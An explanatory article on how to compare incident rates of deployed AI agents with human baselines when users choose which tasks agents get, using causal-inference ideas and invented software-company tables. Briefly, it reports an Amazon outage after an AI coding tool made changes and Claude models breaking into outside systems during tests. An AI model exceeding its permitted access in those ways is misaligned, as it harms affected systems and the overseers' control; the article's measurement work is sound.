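# Comparing the incident rates of deployed AI agents with human baselines when users choose which tasks the agents get

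## Why raw incident rates mislead when users choose the tasks

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as changing code or running commands. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026), which compares agent-supported code changes with human-authored ones, describes a coding agent as a large language model that repeatedly calls outside tools and receives the results until the task counts as complete. Both agents and people make mistakes in this work, and organisations that deploy agents want to know which make more.

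Evaluators usually compare an agent's crude incident rate with a human baseline, which is the incident rate of people. The crude rate is the number of incidents divided by exposure, with no adjustment for the kind of work. An incident is an event that meets a definition of harm or failure that the evaluator wrote down before counting. Exposure is the amount of work in which an incident could have happened, measured in tasks, code changes, hours or miles, depending on the field.

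Public claims about agents often don't include even a crude incident rate. In December 2025 an Amazon cloud service failed after engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro make changes, according to the Financial Times. Fortune (2026) reported that internal Amazon documents at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", and that the reference to AI disappeared before a related meeting. Amazon responded, according to The Decoder, that misconfigured access controls had caused the December outage and that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Neither claim gives a rate, because the "trend of incidents" lacks a denominator and Amazon's statement has neither a numerator nor a denominator.

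In most workplaces the use of agents is self-selected, meaning that workers or customers, not the evaluator, decide which tasks go to the agent. They often decide based on how hard or risky a task looks, so agents and people end up with different case mixes (shares of easy, moderate and hard tasks). Even if an organisation counts incidents carefully, the crude rates for agents and people then differ partly because their work differs.

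### An invented example

Suppose engineers at a software company can either give a code change to an agent or write it themselves. A change counts as an incident if it causes a fault in the live service. The company classifies changes as routine, moderate or complex, and its records look like this.

*Invented data: code changes and incidents at an imaginary company*

| Kind of change | Agent: changes | Agent: incidents | Agent: rate | Engineers: changes | Engineers: incidents | Engineers: rate |
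|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 16,000 | 32 | 0.20% | 4,000 | 12 | 0.30% |
| Moderate | 3,500 | 35 | 1.00% | 10,000 | 80 | 0.80% |
| Complex | 500 | 25 | 5.00% | 6,000 | 180 | 3.00% |
| All | 20,000 | 92 | 0.46% | 20,000 | 272 | 1.36% |

The crude rates are 0.46% for the agent and 1.36% for the engineers, a ratio of 0.34, so a manager could truthfully report that the agent's changes cause 66% fewer incidents. But the separate rows show that the agent does better than the engineers only on routine changes. It does somewhat worse on moderate changes, and on complex ones it causes five incidents per hundred changes, compared with the engineers' three.

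Both sets of figures are correct. Of the agent's changes, 80% were routine and 2.5% complex, while 20% of the engineers' changes were routine and 30% complex. Complex changes go wrong far more often whoever writes them. From the top row to the third, the engineers' incident rate rises tenfold and the agent's rises twenty-five-fold. The totals therefore depend mostly on who got which changes, and only slightly on the gap between agent and engineer within a row.

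### Confounding by indication

Medicine has long faced the same problem. Doctors choose a treatment based on the patient's condition (the "indication"), which also affects how the patient fares. *Assessment and control for confounding by indication in observational studies* (1999) describes how a drug can be a marker for a medical condition that both triggers the drug's use and raises the risk of the outcome under study. Epidemiologists call the resulting bias confounding by indication. Users often give a task to an agent because it is easy, and easy tasks produce few incidents whether an agent or a person does them.

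*Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses* lists three properties of a confounder: it is associated with the outcome, it is unevenly distributed across the groups being compared, and it is not an effect of the treatment. Task difficulty has the first two in the invented table. Whether it has the third depends on when someone judged the difficulty. A change that an agent botched may well look complex afterwards, so if a company labels its changes in retrospect, the results will influence the labels.

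The bias can go in either direction. The Catalog of Bias, in *Confounding by indication*, describes a systematic review by Remschmidt and colleagues that found some form of the bias in 17 of 23 studies of influenza vaccine. The vaccine could look less effective than it was when people who were already unwell got it and the study didn't adjust for this. It looked more effective than it was when the vaccinated people were healthier to begin with, which the review called "healthy vaccinee bias". Similarly, an agent can look safer than it is when users give it mostly easy tasks.

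Errors of this sort have misled doctors. Stanford HAI's article *Using Clinical Text to Combat Selection Bias in Medical Research* (2021) describes a 2015 study of past patients which suggested that men with prostate cancer lived longer after surgery than after radiation. A randomised trial then found the same survival with either treatment, and doctors who had preferred surgery had to change their practice. One hypothesis is that doctors had offered surgery to younger and healthier men, who were more likely to recover from it. The Stanford researcher Jiaming Zeng and her collaborators searched the free text of doctors' notes for such reasons. In their own records of prostate patients, an ordinary analysis showed somewhat lower survival after surgery than after the alternatives. When they added the frequency of words such as "bladder" and "urothelial", the survival rates moved closer together,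 as the trial would predict. The shift was less clear for lung cancer. Software companies face a similar problem, because an engineer's reason for keeping a task rather than giving it to an agent is more likely to be recorded in a comment thread, if anywhere, than in a database field.

### Kidney stones and Simpson's paradox

Confounding can even reverse the ranking of two options. The standard example comes from London hospitals. *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi* (Charig, Webb and colleagues, 1986) compared ways of removing kidney stones, including open surgery and percutaneous nephrolithotomy, a keyhole operation, with 350 patients for each of these two. A treatment counted as successful if, after three months, the patient had no stones left or only remnants smaller than 2 mm. By that measure, open surgery succeeded in 78% of patients and the keyhole operation in 83%.

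Sorting the same patients by the size of their stones gives a different picture.

| Treatment | Small stones | Large stones | All patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) | 78% (273 of 350) |
| Keyhole operation | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) | 83% (289 of 350) |

Open surgery did better than the keyhole operation on both small and large stones, but worse overall. According to Léon Bottou's essay *Confounding*, this happened because doctors tried to spare patients the complications of open surgery unless the stones were very large. About 75% of the open-surgery patients had large stones, compared with 23% of the keyhole patients. Each treatment's overall success rate is the average of its rates for small and large stones, weighted by these shares. For open surgery that is 0.25 × 93% + 0.75 × 73%, or 78%; for the keyhole operation it is 0.77 × 87%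 + 0.23 × 69%, or 83%. Large stones were harder to treat, and open surgery's greater share of them outweighed its advantage at each size.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, though Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had noticed similar effects half a century earlier. Charig (1995), in *Confounding and Simpson's paradox*, quotes Steven Julious and Mark Mullee, who had reanalysed the kidney stone data and regarded the paradox as an extreme example of confounding. The invented company's rates don't reverse completely, because its agent really is better at routine changes. The weights still mislead in the same way, and an evaluator who looks only for complete reversals will miss most cases of the problem.

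Bottou points out that preferring the split table to the totals assumes that success depends on the patient's condition and the procedure, and that this dependence would stay the same if doctors chose procedures by some other rule. Predicting what would happen under another rule therefore requires holding the patient's condition fixed, and stone size is probably only part of that condition. In Bottou's example, the availability of an experienced surgeon could also have affected both the choice of procedure and its success, and nobody knows whether a table that included it would reverse the ranking again. The three rows of the invented table have the same problem, because the "complex" changes that engineers hand over may be milder than the ones they keep.

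### Splitting the crude difference in two

Any task has two possible results, one if the agent does it and one if a person does it. Statisticians call these potential outcomes, and *Ten Rules for Conducting Retrospective Pharmacoepidemiological Analyses* defines a causal effect as the difference between them. Only one of them ever happens, so if the agent wrote a code change, nobody will see how the engineer's version would have turned out.

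Let $Y^1$ equal 1 if the task would lead to an incident in the agent's hands, and 0 if it would not. Let $Y^0$ be the same for a person. Let $A = 1$ for tasks that in fact go to the agent and $A = 0$ for tasks that go to people, and let $E$ stand for an average, so that $E[Y^0 \mid A=1]$ is the incident rate that people would have had on the agent's tasks. The agent's crude rate is $E[Y^1 \mid A=1]$ and the human one is $E[Y^0 \mid A=0]$. Take the difference between them, then subtract $E[Y^0 \mid A=1]$ and add it back:

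$$
E[Y^1 \mid A=1] - E[Y^0 \mid A=0] = \big(E[Y^1 \mid A=1] - E[Y^0 \mid A=1]\big) + \big(E[Y^0 \mid A=1] - E[Y^0 \mid A=0]\big)
$$

In words:

crude difference = difference on the agent's own tasks + difference in difficulty between the two sets of tasks

"Difficulty" in this identity means only the rate at which people have, or would have, incidents on the tasks in question.

At the invented company, the crude difference is 0.46% − 1.36%, or −0.90 percentage points. If engineers would have had incidents on 0.9% of the agent's changes, the agent's own performance accounts for −0.44 points and the easier work for −0.46. If they would have had incidents on only 0.3%, the agent did worse than they would have done by 0.16 points, and the easier work accounts for −1.06. The crude rates are the same in both cases, so an evaluator cannot use them to determine which is true. Ten million more changes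 of the same kind would make the −0.90 estimate more precise but would not show how to divide it. The evaluator also needs $E[Y^0 \mid A=1]$, the incident rate engineers would have had on the agent's changes. The adjustment methods estimate this rate, beginning with standardisation, which recomputes both crude rates as if the agent and people had done the same case mix.

### How users sort the work

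How much the difficulty of agents' tasks differs from that of humans' tasks, and in which direction, depends on how users assign the work. The best evidence comes from software, and much of it suggests that agents get the easier work. Anthropic (2025), which makes the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They tended to delegate tasks that were easy to check, low-stakes or boring, and to keep high-level design for themselves. One engineer reported handing throwaway research code straight to Claude, but not conceptually difficult work. Escalation also shifts harder work to people, because they take over tasks on which agents got stuck. Any later incident on such a task may well be counted as a human one.

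Supervision can also make raw incident rates misleading. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. 63% said they required approval or warnings before risky actions, and 50% required additional human review for high-risk changes. Amazon introduced mandatory peer review for production access after the Kiro outage. These checks change $Y^1$ to the outcome of an agent with a reviewer, without making the tasks easier, so a low rate is weak evidence about the agent alone.

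Users may not check agents most closely where the risk is highest. In a survey by Wu and colleagues, the 65 respondents who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving agent actions without close review more often than other developers did, for six of the seven kinds of action covered. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, compared with only 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning. These are self-reports, and Wu and colleagues do not claim that their sample represents the profession, but the results suggest that an evaluator should ask who uses the agent as well as what they use it for.

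Users may also give AI the harder tasks. METR (2026), a research nonprofit that measures AI capabilities, ran an experiment in which open-source developers submitted tasks that were randomly assigned to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were withholding some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in two hours but that would take the developer twenty. METR measured speed, not incidents, and long tasks are not necessarily dangerous, but they offer more chances for something to go wrong. Developers also keep some quick tasks for themselves. One Anthropic engineer did not use Claude for anything likely to take less than ten minutes, and 59% of the developers in the survey by Wu and colleagues worked without an agent when doing the task themselves would be faster or easier. If people keep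 the small, safe fixes and give agents the long jobs, comparing raw incident rates is unfair to the agents, as it would be to robotaxis that drove at riskier hours than the average motorist.

The tasks users give an agent also change over time. Over six months in 2025, with models much weaker than today's, implementing new features rose from 14% to 37% of Anthropic's internal use of its coding agent, and design and planning rose from 1% to 10%. An agent's crude incident rate could rise over such a period even as the agent improved, because users had come to trust it with more.

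Some of the work has no human counterpart. The same employees estimated that 27% of what they did with Claude would not have been done without it, including extra tools, exploratory projects, and small repairs that had never been worth the time. For such tasks, $E[Y^0 \mid A=1]$ is the incident rate people would have had on work that no person was going to do.

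## Deciding which comparison to make

Before looking at any incident data, an evaluator should decide how to handle several awkward cases, including work that no person was going to do. Epidemiologists have a method for this called target trial emulation. In *Using Big Data to Emulate a Target Trial*, Hernán and Robins (2016) advise researchers who cannot run a randomised trial to write down the trial they would have liked to run, known as the target trial, and then to analyse existing records in the way that comes closest to it.

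### The trial one would have liked to run

Hernán and Robins use hormone therapy and breast cancer as their example. Their protocol has seven parts, which apply to the invented software company roughly as follows.

| Part of the protocol | Hormone therapy (Hernán and Robins) | Coding agent (invented company) |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Women within five years of menopause, with no history of cancer and no recent hormone therapy | Changes that an engineer would write if the agent did not, with a difficulty label from the day of the request |
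| Options compared | Start estrogen plus progestin and stay on it unless certain illnesses occur, or take no hormone therapy | The agent writes the change and an engineer reviews it, or an engineer writes it and a colleague reviews it |
| Assignment | At random | At random, when work on the request begins |
| Follow-up | From assignment to diagnosis, death, loss of contact or five years | From assignment to 30 days after release, or until the company drops the change |
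| Outcome | Breast cancer, with an oncologist's diagnosis | A fault in the live service, which a judge traces to the change without knowing who wrote it |
| Effect of interest | Effect of being assigned to the therapy, and effect of actually following it | Effect of starting with the agent, on the changes it now gets |
| Analysis | Compare cancer risk between the groups | Compare incident rates, adjusting for what users knew when they chose |

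The guide *Improving the design of observational studies in orthopaedics* explains that the first six parts define the estimand, the exact quantity the comparison should estimate, including the tasks it refers to. The seventh part only determines how to estimate it. Statistical methods can't resolve many arguments about agents' safety records because those arguments are about the first six parts.

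The eligibility rule in the table excludes work that nobody would have done without the agent. That work needs a separate comparison, between having the agent do the task and leaving it undone. Eligibility must also depend only on facts that exist when the task is assigned. Hernán and Robins rule out criteria based on later events, such as including only women who used the therapy at some point during follow-up. A company breaks the same rule if it studies only changes that passed review, or only tasks that the agent finished.

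Counting starts at assignment, and not at release, because an agent that runs commands can do damage before it has finished anything.

Random assignment is the part of the trial that company records can't supply, because users chose which tasks the agents got. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects to the word "emulation" because observational data cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding, so the word suggests a closer likeness to a trial than is possible. Vart still credits the framework with helping researchers find and fix avoidable design flaws, which is also the best reason to use it with agents. Writing the protocol won't remove confounding by indication, but it prevents some errors that would remain even if every task were equally hard.

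### What counts as "the agent" and "a person"

A task can go to an agent alone, to an agent whose work a person reviews, to a person alone, or to a person using AI. Results for one of these arrangements don't apply to the others.

A trial in the courts of Dane County, Wisconsin, shows that a tool's accuracy by itself may not predict how it affects the decisions of people who use it. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) studied a risk score that recommends either cash bail or release without a deposit. The score is a simple advisory formula, not an agent. Judges saw it for a randomly chosen group of arrestees and not for the others. They disagreed with its recommendation in 30% of cases when they hadn't seen it and in about 25% when they had. Seeing the score did not reduce the share of wrong decisions. The researchers also calculated limits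 on how the score would have done by itself, and found that it would have made more mistakes than the judges in predicting missed court dates and new violent crime.

Ben-Michael and colleagues faced the selective labels problem. When a judge demands bail, nobody learns how the arrestee would have behaved if released without it. Similarly, when a code reviewer rejects an agent's change, the company never finds out whether it would have caused a fault. The company can therefore learn little from records of reviewed work about what would happen if the reviewers stopped.

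Review can also distort the comparison if only one side gets it. If two engineers check every change by the agent and nobody checks the engineers' own changes, the agent's lower incident rate may be due entirely to the checking. The comparison is still legitimate if the company is choosing between those two arrangements, but the evaluator should describe it as a comparison of reviewed agent changes with unreviewed engineer changes.

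The human baseline needs the same scrutiny. Engineers often have AI tools open even when they write a change themselves, and some of the developers in METR's experiment were unwilling to do certain tasks without AI. If a company is deciding whether engineers should delegate more, the realistic alternative is an engineer with their usual tools, including AI. A comparison with unaided engineers would be useful to a company considering a ban on AI.

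### Three estimands for three decisions

The evaluator has to say which tasks the comparison is about. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* (Churilov, Hayward and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this choice with mobile stroke units, ambulances equipped to diagnose and treat strokes on the spot. These units serve only patients within a certain radius. One can ask what they do for patients inside the radius, what they would do for patients outside it, or what would happen if every patient got one instead of a standard ambulance. Patients in the city and the countryside differ, so the answers may differ too.

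With $Y^1$ and $Y^0$ again standing for a task's result in the agent's hands and in a person's, the three quantities are

$$
\underbrace{E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid A=1]}_{\text{agent's tasks}}, \qquad
\underbrace{E[Y^1 - Y^0 \mid A=0]}_{\text{people's tasks}}, \qquad
\underbrace{E[Y^1 - Y^0]}_{\text{all tasks}}
$$

Statisticians call these three comparisons the average treatment effect on the treated, on the untreated, and in the whole population. *Demystifying causal inference estimands* (Heiss, 2024) explains them in plain terms, drawing on *Choosing the Causal Estimand for Propensity Score Analysis of Observational Studies* (Greifer and Stuart, 2021). The effect on the treated is the effect of withholding a treatment from those who would have used it, and the effect on the untreated is the effect of extending it to those who did not use it. The effect on all tasks is the average of these two, weighted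 by the share of tasks in each group.

For the invented company, we assume for now that the agent and the engineers would each keep their own incident rates for routine, moderate and complex changes if they swapped work.

| Tasks | Decision | Incidents if the agent does them | Incidents if engineers do them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's 20,000 | Keep using the agent as now, or withdraw it? | 92 | 91 |
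| The engineers' 20,000 | Should the agent take these over? | 408 | 272 |
| All 40,000 | Give everything to the agent, or everything to engineers? | 500 | 363 |

On its present tasks, the agent has almost the same incident rate as the engineers would have had, although its crude rate is 66% lower than theirs. If it took over the engineers' tasks, incidents on those tasks would rise by half. Managers therefore need one number to judge whether present use is safe and another to decide whether to expand it, both from the same records.

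Effects often differ in this way when people choose for themselves. Heiss simulated data on mosquito nets in which people with more to gain from a net were more likely to use one. In that data, nets lowered malaria risk by 16.3 points among users and would have lowered it by 13.6 among non-users. Users who know what an agent is good at will similarly give it tasks that suit it, so a good result on those tasks is weak evidence for giving it the rest. Giving the agent more tasks could also change the incident rates, for instance if reviewers had to read twice as many of its changes.

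The effect on all tasks is the least useful of the three here, because few companies would give the agent every task at once. It also doesn't show that splitting the tasks would be better. If the agent made all the routine changes and engineers made the others, the company would have 343 incidents, fewer than if either made all the changes.

### Hand-offs and unfinished tasks

When a person takes over a task from a stuck agent and the finished work fails, the evaluator has to decide whether to count the incident against the agent or the person. Randomised trials usually follow intention to treat, which counts each patient in the group they were first assigned to, whatever treatment they went on to take. Under the same rule, the evaluator would count a task and any resulting incident under whoever started it, agent or person, even if the other took over. Tesla follows a similar principle when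 it counts crashes that occur just after its driver-assistance system switches off against that system.

Suppose the company's table follows this rule, and engineers took over 100 of the agent's 500 complex changes halfway through. Suppose those 100 changes account for 15 of the agent's 25 incidents. By first assignment, the agent's incident rate is 5% and the engineers' is 3%. If the company instead credited each change to whoever finished it, the ranking would reverse, even though the changes and their outcomes were the same. The agent would have 10 incidents in 400 changes, or 2.5%, and the engineers would have 195 in 6,100, or 3.2%.

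Excluding the 100 changes does not solve the problem, because the agent's rate would still be 2.5%. People step in when the work is going badly, so the tasks an agent completes are the ones that went well.

The same mistake is common in medical research, where it is called immortal time bias. *Specifying a target trial prevents immortal time bias and other self-inflicted injuries* (Hernán, Sauer and colleagues, 2016) gives the hypothetical example of a study of aspirin after colon cancer surgery that counts patients as aspirin users only if they fill three prescriptions. If that takes a year, everybody in the aspirin group has by definition survived that year, known as immortal time, and aspirin appears to save lives even if it does nothing. Similarly, a completed task is guaranteed not to have had any failure that would have prevented its completion.

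The resulting error can be large. *Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (Hansford, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis by Kuehne and colleagues of a chemotherapy for ovarian cancer. With immortal time included, the hazard ratio was 0.56, so patients on the therapy appeared to die at little more than half the rate of the others. When the researchers imitated the design of an actual trial, the ratio was 1.12, and the data were compatible with no effect. The paper also cites a survey of 200 observational drug studies, which found that more than 75% had at least one avoidable bias from misaligned starting points.

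A related bias arises when an evaluator studies only teams that currently use an agent. In one study of hormone therapy, women already taking it seemed to have less heart disease than women who weren't, but a later randomised trial found more heart disease among women assigned to the therapy. Women who had fallen ill soon after starting were largely missing from the study's group of current users. When other researchers reanalysed the study's data, comparing women just starting the therapy with women who were not, they got a result close to the trial's. Teams that had a bad incident in their first week with an agent may likewise have stopped using it, so the evaluator should follow every team from its first day of use.

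The rule of first assignment can seem pedantic when a hand-off comes very early, for example when an engineer looks at a request for ten minutes and then gives it to the agent. Trials allow for this with a grace period, such as a month in which to start a therapy. During that period a task's record fits both options, and the evaluator must not classify it by looking ahead to see who took it on. Hansford and colleagues describe a remedy in which the analyst enters one copy of each case under each option, stops following a copy when its record departs from its option, and reweights the remaining copies to correct for the dropouts.

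Comparing tasks by whether they were first assigned to the agent or a person measures the effect of starting with the agent, including any later intervention by people. It cannot show how the agent would do if nobody intervened. Trial researchers call that kind of effect a per-protocol effect, and estimating it requires data on what people saw during the work that prompted them to intervene. Companies seldom keep such data, so the effect of first assignment is usually safer to estimate. It also matches what a manager can control, which is who gets a task first.

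### Where the human baseline comes from

The most obvious baseline is the incident rate of colleagues who did similar tasks in the same months, on the same code and under the same monitoring. But these colleagues did the tasks that users chose not to give the agent, so users' choices still bias the comparison. The people who delegate least may also differ from their colleagues in skill or caution.

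People did every task before deployment, so data from that period avoids this sorting. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* describes a medical version of this approach, in which researchers compare the actual outcomes of patients on a new treatment with those a model predicts under the old one. A company could similarly fit a model to changes made before the agent arrived and predict how many incidents engineers would have had on the agent's changes. Comparing that prediction with the actual number directly estimates the agent's effect on the tasks it now gets. But if something else changed at the same time, such as the company improving its tests, the comparison would wrongly attribute any resulting drop in incidents to the agent.

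Outside statistics, such as industry failure rates or national crash figures, cover far more work than any one company's records, which helps when incidents are rare. But they seldom describe tasks in enough detail to match them to the agents' tasks. Industry figures are also unlikely to show who began a task that somebody else finished. *Application of the target trial emulation framework to external comparator studies* notes a similar problem in medical research, where the standard intention-to-treat definition is hard to apply to outside data because researchers typically observe which treatment patients started, not which one they were allocated.

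Finally, an evaluator can recruit people and give them the same tasks as the agent. This is the only baseline that lets the evaluator control who does which task, but many published examples are poor or thinly reported. According to *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), a 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found that human baselines in AI evaluations often use small or convenience samples, give people different test items from the models, and lack uncertainty estimates. *HumanVQA* (2026) examined 101 reports on benchmarks for AI models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for participants.

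The remedies are fairly simple. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developers recruited them, what resources they could use, and how their test differed from the AI's. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) recommends giving people the same instructions and tools as the AI system, and testing a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. That sample suits the paper's aim of measuring general human ability, but it would not help the software company, whose alternative to the agent is a trained engineer.

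Recruited baselines are also an expensive way to measure incidents. At the invented company's incident rates, engineers would have to write 1,000 routine changes in a test to produce about three incidents, and a test has no live service to break. For most deployed agents, it is probably best to compare against both colleagues and the earlier period. The way users sort tasks distorts the comparison with colleagues, while changes over time distort the comparison with the earlier period, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone.

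### How delegation worsens the human rate

The human baseline also changes as people delegate. Before the invented company had an agent, its engineers would have had 60 incidents on routine changes, 108 on moderate ones and 195 on complex ones, or 363 in 40,000 changes (0.91%). After delegation their rate is 1.36% because they have given the agent most of the easy changes, though they are just as good at each kind of change as before. The company's total, including the agent's incidents, rises only from 363 to 364.

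The table continues the example. The agent first takes the remaining routine changes, then also takes half of the engineers' moderate ones.

| Stage | Engineers' crude rate | Agent's crude rate | Total incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agent | 0.91% | – | 363 |
| Present delegation | 1.36% | 0.46% | 364 |
| Agent gets all routine changes | 1.63% | 0.42% | 360 |
| Agent also gets half of the engineers' moderate changes | 2.00% | 0.52% | 370 |

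The engineers' rate more than doubles from the first stage to the last, while the total barely changes. A company that compared the agent with current engineers each year would see a growing gap and might conclude that its engineers were getting careless. If it kept the original 0.91% as a fixed baseline, the engineers would look worse than before, and the agent would still look good because its tasks were easy. The total is the only column that isn't distorted by moving tasks between the engineers and the agent, as long as the company's overall work stays the same in amount and kind, so an evaluator should report the total next to the separate rates.

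### Which human, and is human good enough?

Even when the human rate has been perfectly adjusted, we still have to decide whether matching it is enough. People disagree about this most openly in the case of automated vehicles. The section of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act titled *Statement of safety principles* (2024) requires the government to frame its principles so that automated vehicles will be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and so that road safety will be better than it would be without them. A vehicle could meet one requirement and fail the other. Vehicles that were safer than the average driver could reduce crashes overall and still be less safe than a careful driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or exhausted. Vehicles that were as safe as a careful driver could increase crashes if they were so cheap that people travelled far more.

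The standard of competence is hard to turn into a number because crash statistics cover careful and careless drivers together. The draft principles the government published for consultation in 2026 describe behaviour instead of setting a number. *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* lists five themes, including anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules.

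Readers of the online essay *Humans are very reliable agents* disagreed about the same choice. One wanted to compare self-driving cars with a rested, attentive driver, because nobody wants a car that merely beats an average that includes drunk drivers. Another replied that the average matters if robots replace all drivers, and that robotaxis at first replace the average taxi driver, who is probably sober. If cheap robotaxis drew passengers who would otherwise have driven home drunk or tired, the displaced drivers would be worse on average. The right average is therefore that of the people whose work the machine takes over, which is $E[Y^0 \mid A=1]$.

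Others doubt that any human average is an adequate baseline. Tsipursky (2026), in *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, accepts that a robotaxi may be safer on an average road in normal conditions but asks how it will behave in exceptional ones. The essay on human reliability raises a similar worry about rare disasters. It starts from about one death per 100 million miles on American roads, assumes 100 decisions per mile, and concludes that human drivers make a fatal error about once in ten billion decisions. Commenters objected that drivers can correct most bad decisions with the next one, so the figure overstates how reliable each decision is. That objection doesn't affect the essay's broader point that a system can do well on average and still fail catastrophically in conditions nobody anticipated. Copies of one agent may also share a fault and make the same mistake in thousands of places at once,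 which a rate per task does not capture. An absolute limit makes more sense than a human comparison for harms of that size.

The choice of comparison can change the verdict even on the invented agent's best work, routine changes, where its incident rate is 0.20% and the engineers' average is 0.30%. Suppose that a tenth of the engineers wrote a tenth of their routine changes but caused half of the 12 incidents. The other engineers then had 6 incidents in 3,600 changes, or 0.17%. The agent's rate is lower than the engineers' average, slightly higher than the careful majority's, and higher than an absolute limit of one incident per thousand changes. The evaluator should write the chosen standard into the protocol before seeing any of these rates.

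## Counting incidents and exposure the same way for agents and people

The invented company's protocol defines an incident as a fault in the live service, but the company can count only the faults that somebody notices and records. It may notice a larger or smaller share of an agent's faults than of an engineer's. Epidemiologists call the process of finding outcomes ascertainment, and if it differs between the two groups, the result is ascertainment bias, or detection bias. Núñez and Matthews (2025), in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*, describe this bias as a systematic difference in how outcomes are determined, which arises because people know who got which treatment.

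### How uneven recording creates a difference

Let $r_A$ and $r_H$ be the true rates at which the agent and people cause incidents on comparable tasks, and let $d_A$ and $d_H$ be the shares of those incidents that reach the company's records. The ratio of the recorded rates is then

$$
\frac{r_A\, d_A}{r_H\, d_H} = \frac{r_A}{r_H} \times \frac{d_A}{d_H}
$$

If the agent and the engineers have the same true incident rate, but the company records 90% of the agent's incidents and 60% of the engineers', the agent appears to cause 50% more incidents. Similar recorded counts can also hide a real difference. The invented company recorded 92 incidents on the agent's present tasks, and its engineers' recorded rates imply 91 for them on the same tasks. If it recorded the same 90% and 60% of incidents here, the true numbers would be about 102 and 152, so the agent would be causing about a third fewer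 incidents than the engineers would. Adjusting for task difficulty can't correct this, because the records are incomplete at every level of difficulty.

How hard people look for incidents can change the measured rate severalfold. *Timing of pharmacological thromboprophylaxis in severe traumatic brain injury*, a review of medical studies, reports blood clots in 5.5% of patients when doctors investigated only for a clinical reason. The rate was 15.1% in a study that scanned patients on the seventh day and 20.7% in one that scanned them twice a week. The patients differed between studies, but how hard doctors looked probably explains much of the gap.

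Companies can search an agent's work far more thoroughly than a person's, because software can log every command the agent runs. In 2026, after learning that Claude models had broken into outside systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training and other internal work. An automatic scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar severity. An earlier search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed one of the four, which happened in January but was not discovered until August. The count rose from three to four without any new incident, because the company looked harder.

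Nobody keeps a comparable record of people's work. *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, a report by the inspector general of the US health department, found that hospitals' own systems missed half of the harm that the inspectors had identified. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that 46% of the missed events went unrecorded because staff had not considered them harm, and 18% because the hospital did not normally record events of that kind. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* cites a review in which voluntary reporting caught only about 4% of the events that a systematic search of patients' records found.

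Human drivers often don't report minor crashes, so comparisons with robotaxis miss some incidents. Software teams probably miss some too. In the talk *The Un-Incident*, Deuschl (2025), a product lead at the software company Dynatrace, estimated from experience that 30–60% of incidents never enter formal tracking. This is one practitioner's guess, and it doesn't show whether agents' incidents are more likely to be tracked than people's.

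These gaps tend to make agents look worse than people, but repairs can make them look better, because a reviewer who corrects an agent's mistake before release removes it from the count. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied accepted pull requests (proposed code changes) that agents had opened in popular open-source projects. Excluding OpenAI's Codex, which does not sign its commits (saved sets of changes), they could attribute every commit to an agent in only 54.1% of these pull requests. People or automated tools had probably contributed to the rest, though some of the unsigned commits may have come from agents.

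Agents also repair their own work after release. They opened 69.6% of the later pull requests that fixed faults in their own accepted changes. If a company logs an incident only when a person reports one, its records may miss a fault that an agent introduces one day and fixes the next.

### Finding incidents the same way on both sides

The evaluator needs one written definition of an incident that applies to both agents and people and does not depend on how people respond to a fault. Cortex's *Engineering in the Age of AI*, a benchmark report by a company that sells software to engineering teams, measures failed changes by counting only the releases that a team rolled back, which leaves out faults fixed with a quick patch. If engineers patched their own faulty changes but rolled back the agent's, this measure would count only the agent's faults.

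Evaluators should then look for incidents in the same way for agents and people, using evidence that exists for both, such as monitoring alerts, customer complaints and later repairs. Agents' transcripts can help explain why an incident happened, but using them to find incidents would bias the comparison against agents. One model is the "trigger tool" used in hospitals. Patients' records are selected if they contain a clue such as an abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion, and a reviewer then decides whether the patient came to harm. The Estonian study cites a review in which reviewers using one such tool agreed with each other in 83–94% of cases.

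Takerngsaksiri and colleagues did something similar with code. They searched for later pull requests that were labelled as fixes, had been accepted within 30 days, and edited at least one of the same substantive files. An AI model, checked against human judgements, then decided whether each candidate repaired the original change. Of the agents' pull requests, 22.9% had a candidate fix but only 4.5% had a verified one. This stricter definition cut the rate fivefold but changed the comparison with people much less. In the same projects and period, the odds of a candidate fix were 1.41 times as high for agents as for people, and the odds of a verified fix were 1.62 times as high. The researchers did not match the tasks by difficulty, so the difference could still come from the kind of work agents got, but it is unlikely to come from searching more thoroughly for fixes to one group's code.

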